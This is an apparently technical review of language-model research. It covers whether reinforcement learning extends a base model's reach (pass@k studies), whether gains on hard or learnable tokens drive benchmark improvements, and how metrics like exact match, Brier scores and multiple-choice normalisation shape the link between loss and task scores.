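Yue and colleagues tested a trained model and its base model on 30 competition problems. The trained model solved 19 within the allowed attempts, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. They conclude that the base model limits what its trained version can do. But they found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, extends the range of problems the model can solve.

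A model given many attempts may reach the right final number by guessing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also correct, and found a trained 32-billion-parameter model ahead of its base at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand and found sound reasoning from both models on most of them, but there were only a handful of these problems. Guessing can't easily explain their programming results, because answers had to pass a set of tests and the base model still caught up with the trained one.

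A second objection is that 450 training steps may be too few, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, cite an earlier reply, ProRL, which reported that after prolonged training a model solved problems the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. Their own experiment shows how that could happen. They trained a small model from scratch on single steps of a symbol puzzle, such as replacing "dff" with "b". The model then had to reduce long strings to one symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

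Even with 1,024 attempts, the base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine several steps into one valid shortcut. These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than single steps only at about 12,500, so a short experiment would have missed them. The same method also worked with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The token limit matters, however, because part of what the model gained was a shorter way to write reductions whose individual steps it could already perform.

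Longer training doesn't always keep widening the range of problems a model can solve. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model for thousands of steps. Pass@1,024 rose early, then levelled off, while one-attempt accuracy kept climbing. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a much smaller model solved only after training, but its base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

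Total scores can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems individually and found that training made some solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Pass@256 didn't show this because more problems became unsolvable than solvable. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found that training widened coverage for models with 3 to 4 billion parameters but narrowed it for the largest models tested. The smaller models still had to learn basics, such as how to format a request to an outside tool.

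Much of the conflict seems to come from the choice of tasks. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains at 128 attempts only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues used standard maths and programming problems, which pretraining covers more thoroughly.

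The two positions are also less opposed than they sound. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so a "new" solution can only mean one that was too rare to find in a realistic number of attempts. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 25% of the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will produce the whole solution 35% of the time. It can now solve a problem that was out of reach, even though training only strengthened steps that were already common.

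### Loss as a ceiling on ability

If Yue and colleagues are right, a base model's coverage, not its loss, limits how far post-training can raise scores. A company could keep improving its products on one base model until their first attempts were as good as the base model's best of several hundred. In the table above, first attempts after training are still more than 40 points below that level on new problems. Scores could therefore rise a lot while loss stayed nearly constant, as they did from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1 and o3. Eventually the gains would run out, and only better pretraining or distillation could restart them.

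If reinforcement learning can build new procedures out of old steps, even the base model's coverage does not strictly limit what the trained model can do. *Ring-Zero* describes pretrained knowledge as a "rigid upper bound", but its trained model's pass@1,024 rose above the base model's before levelling off. The bound here is the set of facts and techniques in the pretraining data, which no one can measure in advance.

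Loss can still predict how well a model will do after reinforcement learning, at least among similar models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games. They fine-tuned four sizes on examples of move-by-move reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move was right. The results fitted

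R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where R is the one-attempt score, L the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the score at that amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase.

The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at the lowest reference amount and −0.99 at the highest. Loss predicted scores after extensive reinforcement learning better than scores before it. Models with more pretraining text also improved faster. A billion-parameter language model tested on maths at 14 points during pretraining showed the same pattern.

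This is good evidence that pretraining still matters after heavy post-training. But the chess models shared one kind of data, one basic design and one post-training method, and loss already tracks ability under conditions close to these. A correlation across such models predicts how they will rank, but not the best performance any of them can reach. Shen and colleagues also found that the effect of reinforcement learning depended on the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that already had a high probability. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move instead. For the larger models, pass@16 barely changed.

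The dispute affects which tests could give early warning under Pachocki's proposal to use loss in safety standards. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the base model already has, developers could estimate a future product's abilities by giving the base model hundreds of attempts at dangerous tasks. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers some support for this, since it found that base models with higher pass@k generally scored higher after reinforcement learning. If long training can assemble new procedures, the final product could succeed at tasks the base model failed on every attempt, so developers would have to repeat the tests throughout post-training.

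## Do gains on hard tokens explain better task scores?

The idea that progress is concentrated in a small, hard part of the text combines three claims: a model's gains are uneven across tokens, the large gains fall on hard tokens, and those gains cause the better task scores. Each claim needs its own evidence. Unevenness is easy to find, because almost any change to a model affects some tokens more than others. Showing that gains on hard tokens cause better task scores requires an experiment that changes how well a model predicts those tokens and as little else as possible.

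### Learnable tokens and noise

Let q be the true probabilities of the next token at some point in a text, and p the model's. The model's expected loss there is

expected loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q), the entropy of the true probabilities, measures how unpredictable the token is. It is the token's irreducible loss, so training can reduce only the rest of the loss, the KL divergence. The next digit of a stranger's phone number has an entropy of about 2.3 nats. A model that can't multiply may have the same loss on a digit of a product, but the true entropy of that digit is zero, so all of the loss is removable.

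Researchers can't separate these cases using a single model's loss or the entropy of its predictions, because a model that can't multiply may spread its probability over ten digits just as it does for a phone number. They need a second source of information, such as a stronger model or the same model with more context.

### The trap in choosing tokens by loss

Using one model's losses to define the hard tokens can make another model seem better at them even when the two are equally good. Suppose models A and B each give the right token a probability of 0.9 on a random half of the tokens and 0.1 on the rest, independently of each other. Both have an average loss of 1.20 nats. If a researcher defines the hard tokens as those where A gave the right token a probability of 0.1, A's average loss on them is 2.30 nats. B gave the right token a probability of 0.1 on only half of them, so its average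 loss is still 1.20 nats. B seems much better at hard tokens, but A would have seemed better by the same amount if the researcher had used B's losses to choose them.

Real models tend to fail on the same tokens, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it. If a and b are the two models' losses on a token, the covariance between B's apparent advantage and the loss used for choosing is

Cov(a − b, a) = Var(a) − Cov(a, b)

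For models whose losses vary equally, this is positive unless their losses rise and fall in perfect step. Choosing tokens by the mean of the two losses gives

Cov(a − b, (a + b)/2) = [Var(a) − Var(b)] ÷ 2

which is zero when the losses vary equally. Some bias remains if one model's losses are more spread out. A safer method is to choose tokens with a third model, or by a property of the text such as word frequency.

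### Starting from smaller weights

A model's parameters start as random numbers, and developers choose how large to make them. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, drew them from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to a layer. They compared the usual γ = 0.5 with γ = 1, which makes the starting values about 45 times smaller in a layer with 2,048 inputs.

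At first, the benefit shrank as models got larger. Smaller starting values lowered validation loss by about 0.05 nats in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Hang and colleagues traced this to two problems in the architecture. The step that rescales the model's internal values includes a small constant, which swamped those values when they were tiny. The model also tended to direct too much attention to the first token of a text. Hang and colleagues reduced the constant and added gates that regulate attention. Together, these changes lowered the small-start model's loss by roughly 0.08 nats but made little difference to the standard model.

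They trained both versions on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, a quarter of it mathematics. The table gives percentage scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter models with both changes.

| Benchmark | Standard start | Small start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 2.70 | 7.60 | 4.90 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 38.74 | 43.38 | 4.64 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 8.80 | 13.00 | 4.20 |
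| MATH500 (competition maths) | 6.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25.32 | 27.11 | 1.79 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 27.28 | 29.01 | 1.73 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 28.18 | 29.50 | 1.32 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 40.17 | 40.22 | 0.05 |

To find where the improvement came from, they compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to the right token at each of 4 billion positions in validation text:

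gap = 2(p_small − p_standard) ÷ (p_small + p_standard)

This gap is a compressed measure of the difference in loss. If the small-start model's loss is lower by x nats, the gap is 2·tanh(x/2), which is 0.92 for one nat and never more than 2. On most tokens the gap was close to zero or slightly negative, but a minority improved a lot.

Hang and colleagues then sorted the tokens into ten equal groups by the mean of the two models' losses, which reduces the selection bias. The gap between the models was largest for moderately to highly difficult tokens. It was smaller in the hardest group, which was mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict. In one worked example, a derivation about a quadratic function, the gains were on the derivative, the slope, the condition that the gradient is zero, and the critical point.

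This is good evidence that the gains were uneven. The evidence that they fell on hard tokens is harder to interpret, because easy tokens had almost no room to improve. If the standard model already gives a token a probability of 0.95, the gap can't exceed 0.05. The gap shrank in the hardest group even though those tokens had the most room to improve, and this result is more informative. It fits a version of the claim in which progress comes from tokens that are hard but learnable.

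The study doesn't test whether these gains caused the higher scores. Average loss also fell by about 0.08 nats, so we would expect better scores anyway if lower loss means a more capable model. In the Nexus experiments, the optimizer Muon raised average scores by a similar amount with a smaller reduction in loss, although the data and benchmarks were different. Trivia scores improved about as much as mathematics scores, and scores on the mixed reasoning test improved much less, so the pattern across tasks isn't specific to reasoning.

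### Training on selected tokens

Experiments that choose which tokens a model learns from come closer to testing what causes better task scores. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) first tracked the loss on individual tokens while TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 billion tokens of web pages about mathematics. Of about 320,000 validation tokens, 51% had a low loss throughout, 26% went from high to low, 12% went from low to high, and 11% stayed high. Many losses fluctuated between checkpoints, so some tokens probably fell into the rising and falling groups by chance.

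They then trained a reference model on a small, curated collection and ranked the training tokens by

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

The model still received the whole text as input, but only the tokens with the highest excess loss affected its parameters. Suppose the model has a loss of 3.0 on a token and the reference model has a loss of 1.0. The excess is 2.0, so the token probably affects the parameters. A random serial number with losses of 7.0 and 6.9 has an excess of only 0.1, and an easy token with losses of 0.05 and 0.04 has an excess of 0.01. The rule therefore favours hard tokens that the reference model has learned to predict.

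As a control, Lin and colleagues trained the same starting models on the same pages but included every token in the loss. The table shows scores as percentages, including an average over nine maths tests.

| Model | Tokens that count | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | All | 6.4 | 2.4 | 21.6 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | Top 60% | 29.8 | 14.0 | 38.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | All | 42.9 | 22.2 | 55.8 |
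| Mistral, 7 billion | Top 70% | 66.9 | 31.0 | 66.2 |

Hard tokens are probably not the main reason for these very large gains. The reference model had trained on 500 million tokens of high-quality mathematics, including synthetic problems, and the control models got no information from that text. The reference model's losses could steer the main model towards passages that resembled benchmark solutions. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model only on the ordinary web pages, the best version raised the average on six maths tests from 21.5% to 24.8%, and the GSM8K score only from 6.3% to 7.1%. They designed that version to filter out noisy tokens, so this smaller gain may come more from ignoring unpredictable text than from learning hard text.

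The GSM8K gap between the two TinyLlama versions also fell from 23 points to 8 after Lin and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same 69,000 worked solutions.

They also compared scores with losses at five checkpoints. Maths accuracy rose as the loss on selected tokens fell, and they report the opposite relation for unselected tokens. This suggests a link, but all five checkpoints come from a run trained to lower the loss on selected tokens, so that loss would tend to fall as accuracy rose anyway. The selected tokens also made up 60% to 70% of the text, so the method is closer to dropping the least useful tokens than to concentrating on a small, hard part.

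Later work tries to do without the reference model. *ESLM* (2025) says that such a model takes a lot of compute to train and may generalize poorly, and instead selects the tokens with the highest loss or entropy under the current model. This takes less compute but loses the comparison that separated learnable tokens from noise. *ssToken* (2025), which applies token selection to fine-tuning, says reference models have brought substantial improvements but also calls for more flexible methods.

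### Rarer tokens at nearly equal loss

The closest work to a loss-matched test is an older paper, *MiLe Loss* (2023), in which Su, Wu and colleagues trained models with up to 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. They kept every token but multiplied its loss during training by (1 + H)^γ, where H is the entropy of the model's prediction and γ sets the strength of the effect, so that uncertain predictions counted for more.

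For the largest model, ordinary training gave a validation perplexity of 5.473, and the weighted version with γ = 1 gave 5.492, which is an average loss 0.0035 nats higher. Su and colleagues then grouped tokens by how common they are, which avoids the selection bias. The weighted model's perplexity was very slightly higher on the most common tokens, which make up 80% of the text, and clearly lower on the other 20%.

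Most scores rose. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average on eight common-sense tests rose from 58.66% to 59.68%, and the trivia score rose from 26.33% to 28.75%. The score on exam questions barely changed, from 29.38% to 29.68%. After 200 billion training tokens, the advantage on the common-sense tests was 1.33 points. With γ = 2, average loss was 0.024 nats worse than with ordinary training, but the common-sense average was still higher.

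In this experiment, a model got better at rarer tokens and slightly worse at common ones, and its task scores rose by about a point although its average loss did not improve. This is the most direct support for the causal claim among the experiments in this section. But rare tokens aren't the same as hard reasoning steps. Trivia scores improved most, perhaps because trivia answers are often unusual names. None of the benchmarks was devoted to mathematics.

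Su and colleagues also tried focal loss, an existing method that gives more weight to tokens the model assigned a low probability. It helped the smaller models, but at 6.7 billion parameters the average scores on common-sense tasks were slightly lower than with ordinary training. Putting more weight on hard tokens therefore does not reliably help. They warn that their own method could also do harm on noisy data, because noise makes predictions uncertain too.

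### Uncertain tokens in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own attempts, so there is no given next token to predict, but researchers can still measure the entropy of its predictions at each position. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy for over a million tokens of mathematical reasoning by Qwen3-8B. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672. Words with high average entropy included "however", "suppose" and "thus", which often begin a new step. Word endings and pieces of formulas had low entropy.

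They then updated the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the score on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, rose from 45.6% with all tokens to 56.7%, and the average over six maths benchmarks rose from 66.6% to 70.7%. The average gain was 3.0 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and 0.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much lower scores. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the 11-point gain there is about three problems. The 32-billion-parameter model's AIME answers were also 31% longer, which may account for part of the gain.

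Training on fewer tokens might help regardless of which tokens are chosen. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this by comparing high-entropy tokens with randomly chosen ones. High-entropy tokens gave consistently better results in language reasoning, but their advantage was much weaker for problems involving images.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the result. Suppose we learn that an attempt succeeded and ask how much more or less likely this makes a given token. On average, the information about the token can't exceed its entropy:

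I(token; outcome | context) ≤ H(token | context)

A token that the model was almost certain to write can explain little of why some attempts succeeded and others failed.

Entropy is an imperfect guide to which tokens matter. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) found that high-entropy tokens usually have low probability, but that the highest-entropy tokens differ from the least probable ones. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the least probable 1% of tokens often included "wait" and "perhaps", while the 1% with the highest entropy were mostly formatting marks and ordinary mathematical terms. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) found that many words have high entropy in some places and low entropy in others, so a fixed cutoff discards some important reasoning tokens. According to *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026),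 training can also become unstable, or answers can become drastically shorter, even when some high-entropy tokens carry a useful signal.

These results support the idea that a minority of word choices decides whether a solution succeeds. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, because none of them tests whether a base model with lower loss on such words in human text would score higher on tasks.

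### Changing the predictions without training

*LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) changed predictions on hard tokens without changing the model's parameters. It used looped models, which run the same layers several times before producing each token. The method subtracts a fraction of an early pass's log-probabilities from those of the final pass, which penalizes choices that received high probability too soon. The paper defined hard tokens as those on which an early pass gave one choice high probability and later passes shifted away from it.

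On GSM8K, the method raised the Huginn model's accuracy from 33.21% to 36.39%, a gain of 3.18 points. Applying it only to the hard tokens (10.7% of the total) raised accuracy by 2.50 points, while applying it only to the easy tokens (89%) raised it by 1.44 points. The gain per token was about 14 times as large for hard tokens as for easy ones.

The parameters stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that better choices at a few positions improve scores. But the difference between 2.50 and 1.44 points is only 14 of 1,319 questions, and the easy tokens still mattered. The definition of hardness is also specific to looped models and to text the model itself writes.

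### Scoring only the tokens that matter

If one part of the text drives task scores, the loss on that part should predict them better than average loss does. The clearest case is long documents. Perplexity predicts task scores well on short texts, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that several teams found no such relation on long ones.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, suspected that most tokens in a long document are predictable from the nearby text, so that the average mostly measures something else. Their measure, LongPPL, is the perplexity on key tokens only. An evaluator model, which can differ from the model under test, picks the tokens that meet two conditions:

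ln p(token | full text) − ln p(token | last 4,096 tokens) > 2

ln p(token | full text) > −2

The first condition requires the full text to make the token at least 7.4 times as probable as the recent text alone does. The second requires a probability of at least 0.135 with the full text, which removes tokens that are hard to predict in any context. Fang and colleagues checked the conditions on a retrieval test in which they knew the answer tokens. The first condition alone separated answers from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and a combination of both measures did so with 98.2%.

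They then measured perplexity on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared it with scores on three long-context benchmarks. Fewer than a tenth of the tokens in such reports met the first condition. Lower perplexity should mean higher scores, so a correlation near −1 is best.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
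| All tokens, weighted by benefit from context | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

A much smaller evaluator, with 8 billion parameters, gave almost the same correlations. But when each model was used to select its own key tokens, LongPPL no longer separated strong models from weak ones. This is the selection trap in reverse, because the second condition keeps only tokens that the evaluator predicts fairly well, so a model used as its own evaluator will score well on them.

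Fang and colleagues also tested whether training on these tokens helps. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on books, giving each token up to five times the usual weight depending on how much the distant text improved its prediction. After 200 steps, accuracy on LongEval was 46%, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the RULER score was 49.7, compared with 42.7. When the training text was scientific papers, the weighting raised LongEval accuracy only from 14% to 16%, but raised the RULER score from 51.9 to 58.6. The LongEval scores are all even numbers, which suggests that the test had only about 50 questions. The weighting made each training step take about 80% longer, but it usually still gave better results for the same training time.

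This is the strongest evidence for the causal claim, because loss on this kind of token predicts scores and giving such tokens more weight in training raises scores. The setting also favours the claim, since the benchmarks test whether a model can use distant text and the key tokens are chosen for being hard to predict without it. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) gives an example of what average loss can miss. On a 16,384-token arithmetic task, a method for extending a model's context cut overall perplexity from over 100 to 15.38, but perplexity on the answer digits was still about 16, worse than the 10 from guessing digits at random.

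*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings. The gains from longer context therefore aren't confined to a few tokens. But many tokens can improve a little while a few improve a lot, so the number that improve is weak evidence of which ones matter for a task.

The slice also has to suit the task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used LongPPL to compare styles of step-by-step reasoning in short texts. LongPPL's rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) looked for individual tokens in ordinary text whose perplexity relates to benchmark scores. Single tokens beat passages and whole documents in 15 of 20 comparisons of the strength and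 spread of these relations. Searching so many tokens will turn up some that match the scores by chance, so any chosen set needs testing on models that weren't used to choose it.

### Hard tokens are not hard problems

Solutions to harder problems can be easier to predict on average, so hard tokens aren't simply the ones in hard problems. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, measured the loss of MiMo-7B, a publicly available model, on the written solutions in the MATH dataset, which grades its problems from level 1 to level 5. Average loss fell slightly as difficulty rose (r = −0.249). For solutions that the model wrote itself, the correlation was −0.158.

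Total loss did rise with difficulty, because harder problems have longer solutions. If an easy solution has 100 tokens and an average loss of 0.3 nats per token, its total loss is 30 nats. If a hard one has 500 tokens and an average loss of 0.2, its total loss is 100, so the model is far less likely to produce it even though its tokens are more predictable on average. Much of a long solution may be routine algebra. The solution to a hard problem can therefore be a long series of easy tokens in which any mistake can make the answer wrong, and a model could get better at such problems by becoming slightly more reliable on tokens it already predicts well.

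The weak correlation doesn't rule out a few decisive tokens in each solution, because averaging over a solution can hide them just as averaging over a corpus can. In *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the loss over a full solution mostly reflects style and chance variation. They got a better indication of difficulty by adding random noise to the model's parameters and measuring the loss over the first 100 tokens, where the model restates the problem and plans its approach. On medical questions, this early loss matched another model's difficulty ratings better than solution length did.

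### An experiment on the causal claim

None of these experiments changes only how well a model predicts learnable hard tokens and then compares task scores at equal average loss. The MiLe Loss study comes close, but it sorted tokens by frequency and had no dedicated mathematics benchmark. The Rho-1 study had several mathematics benchmarks, but its method used information from curated text.

A better experiment would first sort the tokens using separate models, several weak and several strong, all trained on ordinary text without benchmark-style problems. Tokens that only the strong models predict well would count as learnable, and tokens that both groups predict badly would count as noise. Averaging over the models in each group would limit the selection trap.

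The researchers would then continue training copies of one base model on the same text in the same order. Some copies would give extra weight to learnable hard tokens, others to noisy tokens, easy tokens or a random selection. Each subject would have the same total weight in every copy, so that no copy learned more mathematics, for example, than the others. They would use several strengths of weighting, repeat each run with different random seeds, and compare the copies at equal average loss.

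If gains on learnable hard tokens cause better scores, the copies trained with extra weight on those tokens should score highest, and their advantage should grow with their improvement on those tokens in new text. Extra weight on noisy tokens should not help. If the randomly weighted copies do just as well, the choice of tokens doesn't matter. If copies with different scores also have equal losses on the learnable tokens, something else must cause the difference in scores.

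## How much of the mismatch comes from the way loss and tasks are scored?

Loss and ability could move together even when loss and benchmark scores do not. The rules a benchmark uses to turn a model's probabilities into points can make a steady improvement look sudden or hide it. Average loss has distortions too. If scoring causes most of the mismatch, there is less need to explain it by hidden differences between models or by particular tokens. Researchers can test this by replacing the usual scores with smoother ones and checking whether the mismatch disappears.

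### When every token has to be right

Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long and a model gets credit only if all 50 are correct. The model gives each correct token a probability p and writes its answer by sampling from its probabilities, so its chance of full credit is p⁵⁰. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers the loss on these tokens by 0.010 nats and lifts the success rate from 36% to 61%. For an answer of n tokens with an average loss of L,

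success rate = exp(−n·L)

| Probability of each correct token | Loss in nats | Success, 1 token | Success, 5 tokens | Success, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 95% | 77% | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 98% | 90% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the loss by 0.054 nats but adds only 7 points to the score on long answers. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers the loss by a fifth as much and adds 24 points. By then the score on one-token answers is already close to its maximum. Someone who saw only the long-answer scores might conclude that the model had suddenly learned something.

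Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the abruptness came from the researchers' choice of metric. In one of its examples, as described in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 models rose sharply and unpredictably on tasks with long answers. Token edit distance, which counts the tokens that would have to change to make an answer correct, improved smoothly for the same models.

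The formula shows the approximate shape of the curve but doesn't predict actual scores. A model that always writes its most probable token would get all 50 tokens right whether it gave each correct token a probability of 0.98 or 0.99. For such a model, the rate that compounds is the share of positions where the correct token ranks first. Errors also cluster, because a model that misreads a problem gets many tokens wrong at once, and most problems have more than one acceptable solution.

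### A smooth score can measure the wrong thing

The survey objects that edit distance rewards answers for looking right. If a model is asked to add 4237 and 5487 and writes 2724 instead of 9724, its answer is only one token away from correct by this measure, but it is off by 7,000. Edit distance could improve steadily while a model learned how long the answer should be and how it should end, without learning to add. The survey also notes that Schaeffer and his co-authors described their mathematical model as matching the observed trends qualitatively, without error bounds or statistical tests.

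Du and colleagues found a similar weakness in the Brier score. On four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly distributed, a model that always answers A with complete certainty scores 1.5, and one that always spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. A smooth fall from 1.5 towards 0.75 therefore shows only that a model has become less sure of its guesses. For this reason, Du and colleagues did not accept smooth Brier curves as evidence against the loss thresholds they had found.

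If the answer to an exam question is a single letter, compounding can't explain a threshold in scores, but the question's format might. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* that scores based on the wording of the answers track progress across a wide range of model sizes, whereas models can't use lettered options until they have several billion parameters. Some thresholds may therefore show when a model learns to answer with letters rather than when it learns the subject.

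### Multiple-choice scores depend on the wrong answers

Suppose a model gives the right option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.02, one wrong option 0.01 and the other two 0.005 each. After more training, the right option has 0.04 and the first wrong option has 0.05, while the other two are unchanged. The loss on the right answer has fallen by 0.69 nats, but the model now picks a wrong option.

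Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters. They used five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between the compute used to train a model and its score on that question, and they repeated this for each step in turning probabilities into accuracy:

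1. They started with the log-probability of the right answer. On a set of difficult science questions called ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions.
2. They then divided the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the options. In the example above, this share falls from 50% to 40%. Only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75.
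3. Converting these shares into Brier scores made little or no difference, but converting them into right-or-wrong marks weakened the correlations further.

Most of the mismatch came from comparing the correct answer's probability with those of the wrong options, a step that precedes marking answers right or wrong. A smoother score such as the Brier score can't remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that to predict accuracy, researchers must also predict how probability shifts among the wrong options as models grow.

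A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can tell the right answer from tempting wrong ones, which the loss on the right answer leaves out. That ability is part of knowing a subject, so it is debatable whether the resulting mismatch is a fault of the scoring. But each question has only a few wrong options, chosen by the test's author, and a model can get the question wrong because one of them happens to contain a phrase to which it now assigns a higher probability. Averaging over many questions should reduce that effect, which helps explain why averages over many tasks follow loss more closely than single tasks do.

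### How often scores follow loss in a regular way

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the 46 tasks in the study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify.

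Lourie and his co-authors counted a task as predictable only if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and 39% of tasks met this criterion. Lower loss can still help on the other 61%. For example, a task on which models stay at chance and then improve quickly counts as irregular, although lower loss clearly helps there in the end. Tasks on which scores get worse as loss falls are harder to explain in this way.

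They also compared ten of the tasks with results for the same tasks from a separate project, which used 200 checkpoints of models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Scores on three tasks followed different patterns in the two projects. Scores on CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday questions, rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer options. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Both cases suggest that some irregularity comes from how researchers set up their tests. Nobody has worked out how much of the 61% would disappear under better conditions.

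The choice of validation text can also change the conclusion, even when the models and their task scores stay the same. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, which is cleaned web text, and others on RedPajama, a more varied collection. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, both groups fell on the same curve for HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes. When they measured loss on text in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching the validation text reversed which group looked better for its loss.

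A likely reason is that RedPajama contains code. Training on it lowers a model's loss on programming languages without helping it much with everyday scenes, so the C4 models look stronger at any given loss on code. A better task score can't solve this measurement problem. Researchers have to choose a validation text that suits the task, or compare only models trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues concluded in 2026 that well-chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity of task scores but not eliminate it.

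### Predicting scores before training

If scores follow from a model's probabilities in a regular way, researchers should be able to predict them for models that don't exist yet. Bhagia and colleagues tried this with a "ladder" of 16 small models, which had 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and together used about 1% of the compute of the two models they wanted to predict. They first predicted the task loss, measured in bits per byte on the correct answers, from the number of parameters and training tokens. They then converted it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

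accuracy = a ÷ (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here L is the task loss, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and a, b and k set the curve's height, floor and steepness. The table gives accuracy in percent for the two target models.

| Task | 7 billion parameters, predicted | 7 billion, actual | 13 billion, predicted | 13 billion, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
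| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

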